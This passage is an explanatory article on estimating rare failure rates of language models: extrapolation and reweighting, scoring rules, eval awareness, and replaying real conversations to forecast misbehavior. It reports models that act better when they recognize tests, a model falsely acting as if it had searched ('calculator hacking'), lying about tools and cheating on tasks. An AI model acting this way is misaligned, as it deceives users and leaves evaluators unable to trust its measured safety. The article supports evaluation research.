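The method worked less well for events that could happen in more ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, it reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and for four of the five events tested, it took more computation than direct sampling. A failure such as "the agent deleted important data" can happen in many more ways than these events.

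Reichherzer and colleagues use two versions of a model, one with less safety training and one with more. They calculate how the extra training changed the probability of each token, then apply that change in reverse until failures become common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The reversed model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.

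They rely mainly on extrapolation rather than reweighting. For each failure, they calculate how quickly it becomes more likely as they strengthen the reversal. Averaging these results gives the slope of the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, and they extend a straight line with that slope back to the real model. If the rate is 12% and falls fivefold with each step, it is about 1.7 in 100,000 after 5.5 steps. If it actually falls only fourfold, the rate is 5.9 in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate more than threefold.

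### Failures that the altered model doesn't show

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures, which shows what happens when an alteration misses some of them. The estimates in this selection of their results are multiples of the directly measured rate, so 1 is correct:

| Directly measured rate | Share of its failures that the altered model also wrote | Straight line | Reweighting |
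|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, reweighting gave about 1.3% of the true rate (95% interval 0.8% to 2%). In the second row, the estimate was too high because one rare failure with a huge weight dominated it. Reweighting did better where the altered model reproduced most of the failures. But an evaluator can't calculate the second column without a large direct sample, so comparing the two estimates is a more practical check. If they differ greatly, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both may be missing the same failures, as in the third row, where both were much too low.

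Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because the search never found an input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability. An estimate ten times too low gets 6.7 penalty points and one ten times too high gets 1.4, but an estimate of zero can't be scored. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

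Parulekar and Liu propose a score that works for zeros and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their own method generally did better when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted much more. Penalizing underestimates much more heavily seems more appropriate for deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an estimated rate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

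### Do models behave differently in tests?

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on the test's own prompts. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, that rate will be lower than the real one, and estimating it more precisely won't correct the error. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks that it takes to be real but never on tasks that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 95% of the tasks in a test, the measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the real one.

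Models can recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 99 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seem to explain much of its success.

A model may recognize a test when asked but not think about being tested during a task. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs in one set of tests for scheming and 1.2% of runs in tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Training can increase this awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. Some alignment training at least doubled it.

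There is less evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognizing tests, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests the original 0% was too low, although suppressing the features could also have disrupted the model in other ways.

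### Replaying real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them more realistic. Williams and colleagues take a user's conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated grader then checks for misbehavior. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

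The team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three of these releases, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the forecasts with the rates in actual use. OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, cover only the kinds that involve disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material, so the first two rows are limited to those:

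| Measure | Releases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay predicted whether a rate of disallowed content would rise or fall, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | Several | 12 of 13 |
| Same, using the tests built from difficult prompts | Several | 7 of 13 |
| Replay predicted the direction for all kinds of misbehavior, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | Several | 84% |
| Correlation between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale | Three | 0.91 |
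| Replay came closer than assuming that nothing would change | GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 |
| Same, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | GPT-5.4 | 8 of 11 |
| Largest error | GPT-5.4 | 21 times too low |

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. A forecast that repeated the old rates could also correlate strongly with the new ones. By the team's main measure, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. It was more useful when rates did change, and those changes are what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

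The same graders also scored the forecasts and the real conversations, so a close match doesn't show that either rate is right.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The biggest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product rather than from using older conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

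Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model comparing a real transcript with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team tested this on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, so it may work less well for customers with different software.

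### Replay by outsiders, and its limits

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They used five OpenAI models and compared the results with private data. For the three GPT-5 models they highlight, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average.

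The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools, as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give a model few chances to misbehave in these ways. A test built from chats can therefore be accurate for chats but a poor guide to agents. Bot classifiers similarly did well on the collections they were built from and poorly on unfamiliar accounts.

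Grading without seeing the models' reasoning, as an outsider would normally have to, increased the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew more for some behaviors, roughly tripling for concealed uncertainty.

Replay also doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling. A developer could also replay real conversations with an altered version of the new model and use the token probabilities, which it can access for its own models, to reweight the failures.

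That would be difficult for agents, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 10,000-token transcript would be about 10⁴³. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel, but the longer the task, the more a few transcripts can dominate the estimate.
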